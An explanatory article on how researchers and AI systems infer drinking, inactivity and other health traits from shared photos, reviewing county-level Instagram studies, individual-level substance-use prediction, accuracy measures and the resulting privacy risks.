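# Inferring health and lifestyle from shared photos: accuracy, privacy and safeguards

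## What can be inferred from shared photos, and by whom?

Photos that people share online give evidence of what they eat and drink, how active they are, where they spend their time and sometimes which illnesses they have. Since about 2015, researchers have used such photos to estimate the health of whole US counties, and current AI models can guess at traits of a single person from a handful of pictures. Computer scientists use the term "attribute inference" for estimating a trait that a person has not stated from other data about them.

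Someone posts a photo of a restaurant table with four glasses on it to Instagram on a Sunday. The image shows glasses, plates and perhaps somebody's hand. It does not show who drank from the glasses, and it may not show what was in them. The owner adds hashtags, which are labels such as #brunch, and these show how the owner chose to present the occasion. Image-recognition software adds machine-generated tags, such as "glass", "liquid" or "beverage", usually with a confidence score for each. Metadata, the data that a phone or platform stores or posts with a photo, such as time, place and account name, links the scene to a date, an address and an account.

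All four together support the modest conclusion that this account posted a picture of drinks from that restaurant on that Sunday. The owner was probably there, although people do post old photos and other people's photos. A viewer can only guess whether the owner drank alcohol. Judging whether the owner drinks too much requires knowing how much they drink over months, which a photo of one table can't show. Photos of a hundred tables from the same account would be better evidence.

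Hashtags and machine-generated tags often differ for the same picture. *Is Saki #delicious?* (Ofli, Aytar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a burger meal that its owner tagged #foodie, #hungry, #yummy and #burger. The study's software returned #burger, #chicken, #fries, #chips, #ketchup and #milkshake, so only #burger appears in both lists. The difference matters most for stigmatised behaviour, which people tend not to label or report. Someone who posts a party photo may well leave out #alcohol even though the picture shows bottles. *Social Media Image Analysis for Public Health* (Garimella, Alfayad and Weber, 2015) gives this as a reason to try machine-generated tags when predicting the health of counties.

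The software's labels are a less objective record of what a picture shows than Ofli and colleagues take them to be. They trained their program on Instagram photos, using the posters' own hashtags as the right answers, so it picked up some of the posters' tagging habits. Its accuracy on photos held back for testing was 51.5%.

A photo can also reveal things that neither kind of label mentions. In *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2025) classified what can be private in an image, starting from data protection laws. Besides faces and identity documents, their classification covers prescriptions, health devices, GPS data, home interiors, landmarks, and people who happen to be in the background, which at the restaurant would include the people at the next table.

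### From photo to claim

Getting from a pile of photos to a statement about health takes five steps: collection, tagging, aggregation, a statistical model and a prediction.

The way a study collects photos determines whose photos it covers. In early 2016 Ofli and colleagues gathered data on about 72 million Instagram images under six food hashtags. About 26 million of these had a location, and about 4 million fell inside a US county. The team then kept only counties with at least 2,000 posts, and only images with at least one reasonably widespread hashtag. That left 1.9 million posts from 194 of the 3,141 counties with health statistics. The study therefore describes places where many people photograph and label their food. The restaurant photo could have been included if its owner had tagged it #lunch, but not if the only tag was #brunch, which was not among the six.

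Software then turns each image into words. The program in this study had labels for 1,170 dishes, ingredients and drinks, and the team used the 30 most likely labels for each photo. At that time a research team needed either a commercial tagging service or its own classifier, but by 2023 this was less true. *The promise of zero-shot learning for alcohol image detection* (Bonela, Nibali and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP, a general model that matches pictures to phrases. Without extra training, CLIP did about as well as a purpose-built alcohol detector on two of three tasks, but the detector was better at telling similar drinks apart.

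To aggregate the tags, the analyst counts the photos with each tag in each county and records the counts in a table, with a row for each county and a column for each tag. The restaurant photo adds one to the "glass" column of its county. The analyst then rescales each row so that counties with many posts don't dominate the rest. To study people instead, the analyst gives each account a row, and the arithmetic can stay the same.

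Training the model requires cases with known answers. For counties, these answers are published statistics, such as the share of adults who smoke or drink excessively, and for people they can be responses to a health questionnaire. A regression assigns each tag a weight so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the known figures. If "glass" is common where excessive drinking is common, it tends to get a positive weight, whatever the reason for the link.

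Prediction applies the weights to a county or an account whose true figure was not used to fit them. Errors from all the earlier steps carry over into the prediction, including missing photos, wrong tags and errors in the health data.

A vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, makes most of this unnecessary. A user can upload a photo and ask a question without a table or health statistics, but has no measured error rate unless someone tests the answers.

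### Counties and people

Population-level inference estimates a statistic for a group or area, such as the share of excessive drinkers in a county. Individual-level inference estimates a trait of one person.

County estimates and estimates about individuals raise different privacy questions. A county estimate doesn't identify anyone, but the people whose posts were used may not have expected to take part in a health study, and residents may have to live with their county's reputation. An estimate about one person is linked to that person whether it is right or wrong. It can reveal something they deliberately kept private, and an employer or insurer could act on it without their knowledge.

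A result for counties also does not necessarily apply to their inhabitants. Counties with many "glass" photos may have many excessive drinkers, but the photos may come from tourists, or from moderate drinkers in towns with many bars, while the heavy drinkers stay at home and post nothing. Drawing conclusions about individuals from a pattern that holds only between groups is called the ecological fallacy.

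In practice, inferences about counties and individuals are harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because a county estimate is built from individual posts. Anyone who keeps the account names with those posts could group them by person instead of by county.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Studies of counties usually report a correlation, written r, which is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For example, suppose the true shares of excessive drinkers in five counties are 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 percent, and a model predicts 15, 14, 19, 17 and 20. The calculation uses each value's distance from the mean of its own list. Multiplying the two distances for each county and adding the products gives 39. Squaring the distances and adding them gives 90 for the true values and 26 for the predictions, so r = 39 / √(90 × 26) = 0.81. Its square, 0.65,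 is the share of the variance between counties that the predictions explain. r can be high even when every prediction is far off, since adding ten points to each one leaves r at 0.81. Garimella and colleagues reported a percentage error alongside r.

For individuals, the outcome is often yes or no, and a common measure of how well a classifier predicts it is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. Suppose a model gives two risky drinkers scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three other people scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The risky drinker has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a risky drinker and another person, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and real models can be much closer to that. In *Identifying substance use risk based on deep neural networks*, which used Instagram data, a model for alcohol risk reached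 0.54 from images alone and 0.65 from images, captions and comments together.

Neither number means much if the analyst computes it on the same cases used to fit the model. Garimella and colleagues had 1,750 machine-generated tags and only 100 counties, and with that many weights to adjust, a model can match every county by chance. They therefore used cross-validation, fitting the model on 90 counties, predicting the other ten, and repeating this with a different ten until they had predicted all 100. This does not test whether the model would work in another year or on another platform, because all 100 counties' data come from the same batch of Instagram posts.

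### Why researchers turned to pictures

Before 2015, this kind of research mostly used text. Wongkoblap, Vadillo and Curcin (2017), in *Researching Mental Health Disorders in the Era of Social Media*, reviewed 48 studies that tried to predict mental health from social media. Text analysis was the most common method, though several studies used images. Researchers relied on text largely because Twitter let them download large samples of posts for free.

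Images appealed to researchers because people shared so many of them and because software had become able to recognise what was in them. Garimella and colleagues cite 1.8 billion images shared online each day, against 500 million tweets, and point out that after a social gathering people are more likely to post a picture than a written summary. On Food-101, a standard test of recognising 101 kinds of dish, accuracy rose from about 51% to 79% within a few years, and Ofli and colleagues reached 80.9%. Researchers continued to use text, and as late as 2018 relatively few public health studies used image-sharing platforms.

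In *#Healthy Selfies*, Muralidhara and Paul (2018) analysed pictures and words together. They collected 96,426 English-language Instagram posts by searching for 269 health-related hashtags over four weeks in autumn 2016. Microsoft's image-recognition service supplied tags for 79% of the images. The researchers then used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together. Their version came from work on articles that exist in several languages, and they treated hashtags, caption words and image tags as three languages describing the same post.

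Of the 150 topics, 47 were about health, and diet and exercise were by far the most common. Hashtags identified the subject best, and captions gave the context. Image tags were good for food and drink (the alcohol topic's tags included "alcohol" and "beer") but mostly vague elsewhere. "Posing" was the top image tag for diabetes, nursing, hospitalisation and eight other topics. A better tagger would only partly fix this, because a portrait of someone with diabetes may show no sign of the disease. The method also could not separate people who use marijuana from people who advertise it, which matters for counting users.

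### Who can make these inferences

Public health researchers work from outside the platforms, using public posts, and their access is often poor. Instagram offered Muralidhara and Paul no interface for downloading public data, so they wrote a program that queried the site's search page, which returned nine posts at a time. Only 46% of the posts included a location, which was often just the name of a business. Researchers do, however, have health data they can use to train models and check the results.

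Platforms hold far more, including photos meant only for friends and the comments, time and account attached to each upload. They also already tag photos. According to Facebook's *Under the hood*, the company's first automatic descriptions for blind users included "food" and "inside restaurant", and it required a precision of at least 0.8, meaning that at least eight in ten photos with a given tag show the thing. The 2021 version could identify over 1,200 concepts and was trained on billions of Instagram photos and their hashtags, according to Engadget's *Facebook improves AI photo descriptions for the visually impaired* (2021). Facebook built these tags for accessibility, but county studies start from the same sort of material.

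A phone app can reach photos that the owner never shared. In November 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined Meta €805 million over a Facebook feature that used Android users' galleries to suggest posts. ABC News' *Meta fined $887M in Italy over Android gallery photos, videos on Facebook* (2026) reports that the feature was on by default and that one permission covered several functions with different purposes. According to Bradbury's *Facebook may have access to your entire photo gallery* (2026), before the permission request users saw a notice that referred only to enabling "other features". Meta responded that users must grant the permission first and can change it in their settings. The case concerned access to the gallery and did not involve health inference.

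*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) tested what an app could infer about 465 US participants who installed it and gave it access to their photos, contacts, calendar and location. The app picked ten photos from each phone, preferring screenshots, favourites and folders with names like "private" or "secret", and two openly available AI models produced five guesses about each person. Participants rated 48.8% of the guesses completely accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. About one guess in twelve concerned a medical condition. One participant confirmed both an attention deficit disorder and the name of the drug for it.

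Those figures don't measure what photos reveal. Photos appeared in only 15.1% of the models' stated reasoning, less than any other kind of data, while location appeared in 36.3%. The system also chose which guesses to show partly by how likely they were to be right, and nearly a quarter were about "the user or someone close to them", which makes them easier to get right. But the system used only ten photos and three minutes of computing per person, and Radway and colleagues expect companies with more of both to do better.

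Advertisers and data brokers can use what is inferred from a photo without having the photo itself. Radway and colleagues describe a market in which apps and websites collect data, brokers combine and enrich it, and buyers use it to target advertising or to decide who is eligible for public benefits. Brokers could add a guess made from a photo to a person's profile. The trade has so far continued despite low accuracy. Radway and colleagues cite a finding that major brokers were right about people's gender and age bracket 24.4% of the time on average. Brokers' security can also fail. In 2025, hackers stole terabytes of location data from the broker Gravy Analytics, a year after US regulators had sanctioned it for selling such data, including visits to medical offices, without consent.

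Anyone with a chatbot, such as a curious colleague or a former partner, can now try the same thing with some photos and a question, without needing any permissions on the person's phone. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites studies in which vision-language models inferred location, socioeconomic status and lifestyle from innocuous images, and in which several images together gave a more detailed profile. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) used synthetic data to test how much images add to text. The models averaged a score of 4.37 from text alone, and Doubao's score rose from 0.28 to 32.21 when it was also given the images. Scores varied widely by trait, with a top score of 78.39 for occupation, while no model reached 6 for income.

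## How do tags and hashtags predict a county's drinking and inactivity?

Garimella and colleagues presented their county study at the CHI computing conference in 2016. To their knowledge, it was the first large-scale public health research to use shared images. Their photos came from a collection of Instagram posts, mostly from restaurants, that another team had gathered to study eating habits. They took the collection's images from one November, about 18 million, picked the 100 US counties with the most images and drew 2,000 at random from each. They used this small a sample because Imagga, their commercial tagging service, limited how many images they could submit.

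Imagga, a general image-tagging product with no special training on food, returned tags for 189,293 of the 200,000 images. The rest were no longer public. The team kept tags with a confidence score above 20% and dropped any that appeared in fewer than ten counties, which left 1,750 tags. Imagga's most common tags included "food", "delicious", "cocktail", "people" and "gold".

Only 49% of the images had hashtags, so the team drew a second sample of 200,000 images, again 2,000 per county, all with at least one hashtag. They kept the 5,865 hashtags that appeared in at least ten counties. The study therefore compared hashtags and machine-generated tags using different sets of photos, and only the machine-tagged set included people who had written no hashtags.

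As a baseline, the team used each county's age distribution, racial makeup and income, which a health department already has. The outcomes were nine figures from County Health Rankings, a public collection of county statistics. One of them, excessive drinking, is broader than it sounds, because a single occasion can qualify. *Can Twitter be used to predict county excessive alcohol consumption rates?* (Curtis, Giorgi and colleagues, 2018), which used US survey data, defines it as an average of more than two drinks a day for men or one for women, or at least five drinks on a single occasion for men or four for women.

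### From tag counts to a drinking rate

Suppose the software had only two tags, "glass" and "food". County A has 30 "glass" images and 40 "food" images, and county B has 5 and 12. The first step is to divide each count by the length of the county's row, which is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. For A the length is √(30² + 40²) = 50, so the counts become 0.6 and 0.8. For B it is √(5² + 12²) = 13, so they become 0.38 and 0.92. A county with 300 and 400 images would get the same values as A, because only the mix of tags matters.

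If "glass" has an invented weight of 20 and "food" an invented weight of 5, the predicted rate of excessive drinking is 20 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 16% in A and 20 × 5/13 + 5 × 12/13 = 12.3% in B.

To find the real weights, Garimella and colleagues used ridge regression, which makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α Σ wⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the true rate in county i, ŷᵢ is the predicted rate and wⱼ is the weight of tag j. The first part grows with the prediction errors and the second with the size of the weights, and α sets the balance between them. The team used α = 0.1, following an earlier Twitter study. If X is the table of normalised counts, y the list of true rates and I the identity matrix, the solution is w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy. (Such models usually also have a constant term, left out here.)

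Suppose the true rates in A and B are 17% and 12%. Weights of 24.75 and 2.69 reproduce both exactly, so the squared errors are zero, but the penalty is 0.1 × (24.75² + 2.69²) = 62.0. With weights of 20 and 5, the predictions are off by 1 and 0.3 percentage points. The squared errors add up to 1.1 and the penalty is 42.5. The total is 43.6, which is lower than 62.0, so the slightly inaccurate weights are better by this measure.

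Keeping the weights small limits how far a chance pattern in one tag can move a prediction. Small weights seem counterproductive with only two tags and two counties, but they help when tags far outnumber counties, because a perfect fit then means little.

### What the tags predicted

The table gives the cross-validated correlations between the predicted and actual figures.

| Health measure | Hashtags | Machine-generated tags | Demographics | Hashtags + demographics | Machine-generated tags + demographics |
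|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive drinking | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Physical inactivity | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Alcohol-impaired driving deaths | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Smoking | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Obesity | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Food insecurity | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
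| Limited access to healthy food | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Food environment index | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Machine-generated tags predicted excessive drinking with a correlation of r = 0.49, which accounts for about 24% of the variance between counties, compared with 14% for demographics and 5% for hashtags. This is an improvement, but the prediction is still weak. Even after the best possible rescaling, its typical error would be √(1 − 0.24), or 87%, of the error from predicting the average rate for every county. Adding demographics to the machine-generated tags did not help. Adding hashtags to demographics made the predictions worse, probably because the regression fitted chance patterns in thousands of mostly irrelevant columns.

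Inactivity was much easier to predict than drinking, but mostly from demographics rather than photos. Demographics alone gave a correlation of 0.70, explaining 49% of the variance, and adding hashtags raised this to 0.79, or 62%. Machine-generated tags on their own predicted inactivity better than hashtags did (0.58 against 0.46), but they added less to the demographics, presumably because they overlapped more with age, race and income.

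Garimella and colleagues conclude that hashtags did better than machine-generated tags on most measures, with drinking the exception. Whether this is right depends on whether the models include demographics. Hashtags did better on seven of the nine measures in models that do. Without demographics, machine-generated tags did better on five, although the difference for food insecurity was only 0.01.

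### Do people leave alcohol out of their hashtags?

The paper attributes the drinking result to people's reluctance to label stigmatised behaviour. The tags most predictive of excessive drinking included "liquid", "beverage" and "glass", and also "meeting", which the paper interprets as the software's label for something like a party. It notes that people might not write such words themselves. But people don't write #liquid under a photo of orange juice either, so the absence of these words doesn't show that stigma is the reason.

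The explanation that shame keeps alcohol out of hashtags fits the figures for alcohol-impaired driving deaths less well. If it were right, hashtags should be poor at predicting the share of driving deaths that involve alcohol, but they reached 0.51, against 0.26 for machine-generated tags. This share depends on how people get home as well as on how much they drink, so hashtags may predict it by distinguishing cities with trains from places where everyone drives. That would have nothing to do with how people label alcohol, and machine-generated tags could likewise predict excessive drinking for unrelated reasons. Machine-generated tags also had a lead of 0.12 on inactivity, even though a photo of lunch does not show whether anyone exercises.

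A direct test would compare the owner's hashtags with the software's tags for the same photo. Ofli and colleagues made that comparison in 2017, for a different purpose. For each photo, they scaled the owner's food hashtags to add up to 1, did the same with the software's tags, and subtracted the owner's shares from the software's. In their burger example, the owner's only food hashtag, #burger, has a share of 1, and each of the software's six tags has a share of 1/6. The gap is therefore −5/6 for #burger and +1/6 for #fries and each of the other four tags. The researchers averaged these gaps for each user and then for each county.

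If people in heavy-drinking counties were especially likely to leave out alcohol, the gaps for drinks should correlate with excessive drinking. But the five tags for which the gap improved most on the plain tag frequencies for excessive drinking were beef ribs, horseradish, strawberries, Greek salad and flautas, none of which is a drink. One cocktail, the mojito, appeared in the same list for alcohol-impaired driving deaths. Counties where the software found mojitos more often than the owners mentioned them tended to have more such deaths (r = 0.22). The team also briefly tried adding the gaps to the tags in a predictive model, but this did not improve the predictions.

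Some people label their drinking openly, even when it is illegal. In 2015, computer scientists in Rochester, New York, studied underage drinkers on Instagram. According to the University of Rochester's *Data mining Instagram feeds can point to teenage drinking patterns* (2015), the team used software to guess users' age, gender and race from their faces. It then looked for signs of drinking in their photo tags, using a slang dictionary, and in the alcohol brands they followed. The team used the images only to guess these traits because software could not yet recognise bottles and labels well enough, as Volk (2015) reported in *Researchers At UR Use Instagram To Track Teen Drinking*.

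The study covered more than 130,000 users. Underage drinking, like adult drinking, rose at weekends, on holidays and late in the day, and girls seemed to prefer vodka and other spirits to beer. The researchers described underage drinkers as willing to share their experience with alcohol, but their method could find only those who were. They had not yet checked the results against surveys, so the study doesn't show how many drinkers it missed.

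Hashtags may also be weak predictors because people use many different words for the same subject. *Alcohol‐cancer risk communication on social media* found the hashtag #alcohol on only 5.8% of the relevant Instagram posts it examined, compared with 45.1% for #wine and 37.6% for #beer. Its data can't show how many drinking photos have no label. Software that tags all of these drinks "beverage" combines them into one variable, while the owners' hashtags are split across dozens. With only 100 counties, a regression may well predict better from one common tag than from many rare ones.

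Ricard and Hassanpour (2021), in *Deep Learning for Identification of Alcohol-Related Content on Social Media*, combined alcohol hashtags on Twitter into a single measure for each county. They trained a language model on 1.3 million Reddit posts to tell alcohol forums from other forums, and used it to pick out 24 alcohol-related hashtags, including #craftbeer, #winelover and #drunktwitter. Then they counted the tweets with any of these hashtags, relative to population, in 2,641 counties. This rate had a rank correlation of 0.377 with excessive drinking, based on the order of the counties rather than their exact values. The association remained significant after they adjusted for age, sex, income, education and race.

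For the share of driving deaths that involve alcohol, the rank correlation was only 0.063, and the association was not significant after adjustment. This is the reverse of the 2016 pattern, in which hashtags predicted drinking poorly and driving deaths well. The studies differ in platform and method. Garimella and colleagues used every common hashtag, including those about food, and tested their predictions on held-out counties. Still, the Twitter result makes it hard to believe that hashtags fail to track drinking because people won't write hashtags about it.

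### What a photo of a glass stands for

Even when software correctly identifies a glass in a photo, the glass may indicate casual drinking rather than drunkenness. *#Drink Or #Drunk* (Phan, Muralidhar and Gatica-Perez, 2019) compared 2,046 Swiss Instagram posts that had hashtags such as #drink with 1,323 that had hashtags such as #drunk. Microsoft's image-recognition service found more glasses, bottles and tables in the #drink photos, which came more often from restaurants and other food venues. The #drunk photos came more often from parties and nightlife, and 55% of them contained a face, compared with 21% of the #drink photos. Human raters thought that 19% of a sample of #drunk posts could have bad consequences for the person posting, compared with 6% of #drink posts.

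On this evidence, the tags "glass" and "beverage" indicate casual drinking over a meal. They could still predict excessive drinking if both are common in the same counties, which is more likely because the survey counts a single long evening of drinking as excessive. But a model that relies on these tags would be measuring how sociable or well-off a county is, with drinking as one part of that.

Phan and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate the two groups of posts. It was right 82.3% of the time using captions and 75.0% using machine-generated tags, compared with 50% for guessing. Captions may have done better because of how the team selected the posts. To exclude soft drinks, they required every #drink post to also have an alcohol hashtag such as #wine, while only 453 of the #drunk posts had one. They removed the hashtags that defined the two groups before training, but the classifier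 still received a count of alcohol hashtags. Based on these figures, labeling every post with an alcohol hashtag as #drink and the rest as #drunk would be right about 83% of the time in a balanced sample.

A restaurant photo with wine glasses might also indicate wealth. In the 1,384 counties that Curtis and colleagues studied, excessive drinking was more common where people were better off. Its correlation was 0.43 with income (on a log scale), 0.45 with the share of high school graduates and 0.49 with an index that combines the two. Garimella and colleagues also got a correlation of 0.49 from machine-generated tags, but the match is a coincidence, and their 100 counties were a different and much more select group.

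The 2016 baseline included only age, race and income. Machine-generated tags improved on it, so they can't just be a stand-in for the income figures. But the baseline left out education, and a tag that correlates with education could improve on the baseline without carrying any information about alcohol.

Curtis and colleagues controlled for education, unemployment and marriage, and found that the language of tweets still improved the prediction of excessive drinking. So social media probably contains information about drinking that the usual statistics miss. To find out what that information is, they measured how steeply drinking rises with the socioeconomic index (a slope c), then added one topic from the tweets to the model and measured the slope again (c′). The difference, c − c′, is the part of the link that the topic accounts for. Some topics accounted for much of the link, including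 one with the words "ready", "gettin" and "leave", which sounds like people about to go out.

Although that would fit an explanation based on nightlife, Ricard and Hassanpour found slightly fewer alcohol tweets in counties with more bars per head (a rank correlation of −0.177), and no significant association after adjustment. Breweries and wineries were associated with more alcohol tweets, so hashtags may partly reflect the drinks trade. *Alcohol‐cancer risk communication on social media* found that 48.6% of the Instagram posts it examined came from commercial accounts.

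The official rate of excessive drinking is based on what people report in interviews. A model fitted to these rates will reproduce any under-reporting, so it cannot be used to detect drinking that people hide from interviewers, even when it appears in their photos.

### One hundred counties in one month

With 100 counties, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.32 to 0.63 for a correlation of 0.49, and 0.20 to 0.54 for the 0.38 from demographics. These intervals overlap substantially, but both models predicted the same counties, which allows a more sensitive paired test, and Garimella and colleagues report that the difference was significant. However, they made 45 comparisons, testing five sets of predictors against the baseline on nine measures, and about two of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. They also chose the 20% confidence cut-off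 after trying values from 5% to 60% on the same counties. Using one cut-off for all nine measures limited the resulting bias, but the reported correlations are probably still a little too high.

Chance is a bigger problem for the lists of predictive tags. One of the ten strongest predictors of inactivity was #fatgirlstatus, which people used ironically about their own obsession with food. The authors say this makes sense, and perhaps it does. But if 5,865 hashtags were unrelated to each other and to inactivity, the strongest would still reach a correlation of roughly 0.36 across 100 counties. Almost any list of top predictors will include a few that seem to make sense. The correlations in the table are less vulnerable to chance because they are cross-validated.

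The choice of photos also limits the result. Photos taken at restaurants mostly miss people who drink at home, and Phan and colleagues likewise found few posts from homes, although young people often drink there. The 100 counties have the most food photos and make up about 3% of all US counties, so the method may do worse where people post little. Even within this group, Garimella and colleagues report that Arlington, Virginia, "looks" healthier in the data than it is, while Hamilton, Tennessee, looks less healthy than it is.

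"Predicting" a county's rate in this study means estimating a figure that a survey has already measured, not forecasting a future one. A health department would gain more from knowing that drinking had gone up since the last survey, but the photos can't show this because they all come from a single November.

### Has anyone replicated the result?

Detecting alcohol in photos has become much easier since 2016. CLIP, the general model that Bonela and colleagues tested, converts a photo and a list of phrases into lists of numbers, then picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the photo's. In detecting whether a photo shows alcohol, CLIP had an average recall (the mean of the shares of alcohol photos and other photos it classified correctly) of 94.2%, compared with 93.0% for the purpose-built detector. For eight exact categories, such as beer cans and champagne, CLIP scored 73.9% and the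 detector 79.5%.

The wording of the phrases made a large difference. CLIP wrongly found alcohol in 346 of 1,762 alcohol-free photos when given bare names such as "Wine", but in only 50 when given descriptions such as "photo of a person drinking wine". However, about two-thirds of these photos showed sports cars, architecture, seascapes or villas. Photos of lemonade on a restaurant table would be a harder test.

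When few photos show alcohol, even 50 errors in 1,762 can mean more false alarms than correct detections. Bonela and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2% of social media posts contain alcohol. At that rate, 200 of 10,000 photos would show it, and CLIP would find about 182 of them while raising about 278 false alarms. This does little harm in a county study if false alarms are equally common everywhere, since the regression can account for a constant error. If they are more common in some counties, they distort the comparison. Even with better detection, photos of alcohol may not be associated with excessive drinking.

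Much recent work on images and the health of areas uses images other than shared photos. *Observing Health Outcomes Using Remote Sensing Imagery and Geo-Context Guided Visual Transformer* (2026) predicts obesity, diabetes, depression and other conditions from images taken from above, together with data on the people and housing in each area. Adding images to education data alone raised the score for obesity from 0.68 to 0.79 and for depression from 0.19 to 0.65. But for obesity, images plus data on education and race explained 88% of the variance, just one percentage point more than all the area data without images. Garimella and colleagues also found a small gain for obesity, from 0.81 with demographics to 0.84 after adding hashtags.

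Other researchers use pictures of streets. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) describes earlier work that used street-view images and found more obesity and diabetes in areas with limited infrastructure. *AI-Enhanced Analysis of Built Environment Imagery and Neighborhood Obesity in US Cities* starts from evidence that neighbourhood design affects how active people are and what they eat. Street pictures are arguably better evidence of inactivity than photos of meals, but they are less promising for drinking, which mostly happens indoors.

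No one appears to have published a replication of the 2016 drinking result using shared photos. Ricard and Hassanpour's Twitter study supports the general idea that posts track drinking, but it used no images. The closest recent study of shared photos concerns obesity. Li, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Social Media Data to Understand the Impact of COVID-19*, collected about 200,000 tweets with meal hashtags and images from May to July of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Software sorted the food photos into four classes, from "definitely healthy" to "definitely unhealthy". It correctly classified 85% of the validation images, taken from Google searches, but only 64% of a small sample of Twitter photos, in which plates were often crowded or off-centre.

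In 2019, states with more obesity tended to have fewer "definitely healthy" photos (r = −0.36) and more "definitely unhealthy" ones (r = 0.31). Neither correlation was significant in 2020 or 2021. State obesity rates barely changed on average between 2019 and 2020, so the more likely reason is that people changed what they ate or photographed. Restaurants had closed, and food's share of the images rose from 29% to 37%. The 2019 correlations were modest and a pandemic is an extreme test, but a model fitted to the 2019 photos would have been of little use for predicting obesity a year later.

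A proper replication of the drinking result would apply the weights from the original 100 counties, unchanged, to photos from other counties and a later year. This would require many recent Instagram photos with locations, and Instagram controls access to them.

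## How accurately can one person's habits be read from their posts?

Tags that predict a county's drinking can still point to the wrong individuals, as a small numerical example of the ecological fallacy shows. Suppose two counties have 100 adults each:

| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who post photos of glasses | 40 | 20 |
| Excessive drinkers among them | 6 (15%) | 2 (10%) |
| Adults who post no such photos | 60 | 80 |
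| Excessive drinkers among them | 18 (30%) | 16 (20%) |
| Excessive drinkers in the whole county | 24 | 18 |

County A has twice as many people who post glasses and a third more excessive drinkers, so a regression across counties like these would correctly give "glass" a positive weight. Within each county, however, people who post glasses are half as likely to drink excessively as people who don't. Anyone who used the county weights to identify individual excessive drinkers would therefore pick the wrong people. Better image recognition would not help, because every photo in the example does show a glass.

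These numbers are invented, and among real people the link probably runs the other way. Bergman, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Associations Between Substance Use and Instagram Participation*, cite a meta-analysis of 17 studies of adolescents and young adults, in which those who drank more also tended to post or see more about alcohol. The correlation was 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variance. In *The Relationship Between Alcohol-Related Content on Social Media and Alcohol Outcomes*, Steers, Strowger and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that the posts also influence drinking.

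Groups are also easier to estimate than individuals because errors partly cancel out in an average. Li (2026), in *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error*, tested this with meal photos from an Australian feeding trial, whose staff had weighed all the food before and after each meal. Eight current AI models estimated how much energy participants had eaten. Over 148 days of meals, five of the models' average errors were reliably within 10%. For single days, even the best model's errors ranged from about −28% to +27% on 95% of days. Someone who had eaten 2,000 calories could therefore appear to have eaten from 1,440 to 2,540. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the estimates share, such as the underestimation of protein, which occurred with every model.

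### Drinking and drug use from Instagram accounts

In the Dartmouth College study *Identifying substance use risk based on deep neural networks* (2018), Hassanpour, Tomita and colleagues tried to detect risky drinking and drug use from individual accounts. They recruited people in the winter of 2016, mostly through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants gave access to their Instagram posts and filled in a standard screening questionnaire from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse. Of the 3,198 participants, 911 had posted nothing, and the other 2,287 had posted 466,227 images.

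The researchers trained their model on 80% of these people, adjusted its settings on 10% and kept the remaining 228 for the final test. For each person, the model drew 20 images, 20 captions and 20 comments at random. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, turned each item into a list of 300 numbers. The model averaged these lists and classified the person as low or high risk. The team trained separate models for alcohol, tobacco, prescription drugs and illegal drugs.

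Only the alcohol model, with an AUROC of 0.65, did significantly better than chance. Hassanpour and colleagues think the others failed mainly because too few participants were at high risk from tobacco or drugs. They add that people may hide such habits both in their posts and in the survey. If participants hid them in the survey, some of the answers used to train and test the models were wrong, and collecting more posts would not fix that.

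Images contributed little. The alcohol model had an AUROC of 0.54 with images alone, compared with 0.56 with captions alone and 0.60 with comments alone. With 228 people, the 95% confidence interval for an AUROC of 0.54 is roughly 0.46 to 0.62, so the images alone may have been no better than guessing. A much simpler model that only counted the faces in each person's photos also scored 0.54. Adding images to captions and comments raised the score from 0.61 to 0.65, but a gain that small could be chance in a test of this size. Other people wrote the comments, which were the most predictive of the three sources, so being careful about one's own posts offers limited protection.

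Even the 0.65 may partly reflect age and race rather than drinking. High-risk participants tended to be younger, and the odds of being at high risk were about 90% higher for white participants than for Asian or Black participants. Photos and language often reveal both traits, so the model could have used them to predict risk. The 2016 county study compared its tags with a demographic baseline, but Hassanpour and colleagues report no such comparison.

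### Who counts as a risky drinker, and who posts

The Dartmouth study counted any score above the lowest category as "high risk". In their 2020 follow-up, which used the same survey, Bergman and colleagues explain that participants counted as at-risk drinkers if they had drunk more than "a few" alcoholic drinks on even one day in the previous twelve months. Of the 3,117 people in the follow-up, 55% met this definition, and more than 70% of those had drunk that much only once or twice. Someone who did so only at New Year and at a friend's wedding would be in the high-risk group. Given this definition, the 2018 abstract is misleading when it describes the result as estimating the risk of "alcohol abuse".

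The follow-up also examined how much people posted. Among white men aged 26 to 38, the reference group, at-risk drinkers had 88% more posts than others (a predicted 104 versus 55), and their odds of having posted anything were 52% higher. The relationship didn't differ significantly by age or gender, but among Hispanic participants, at-risk drinkers and others posted about equally often. The Dartmouth model could make little use of differences in how much people posted because it drew the same number of items from every account.

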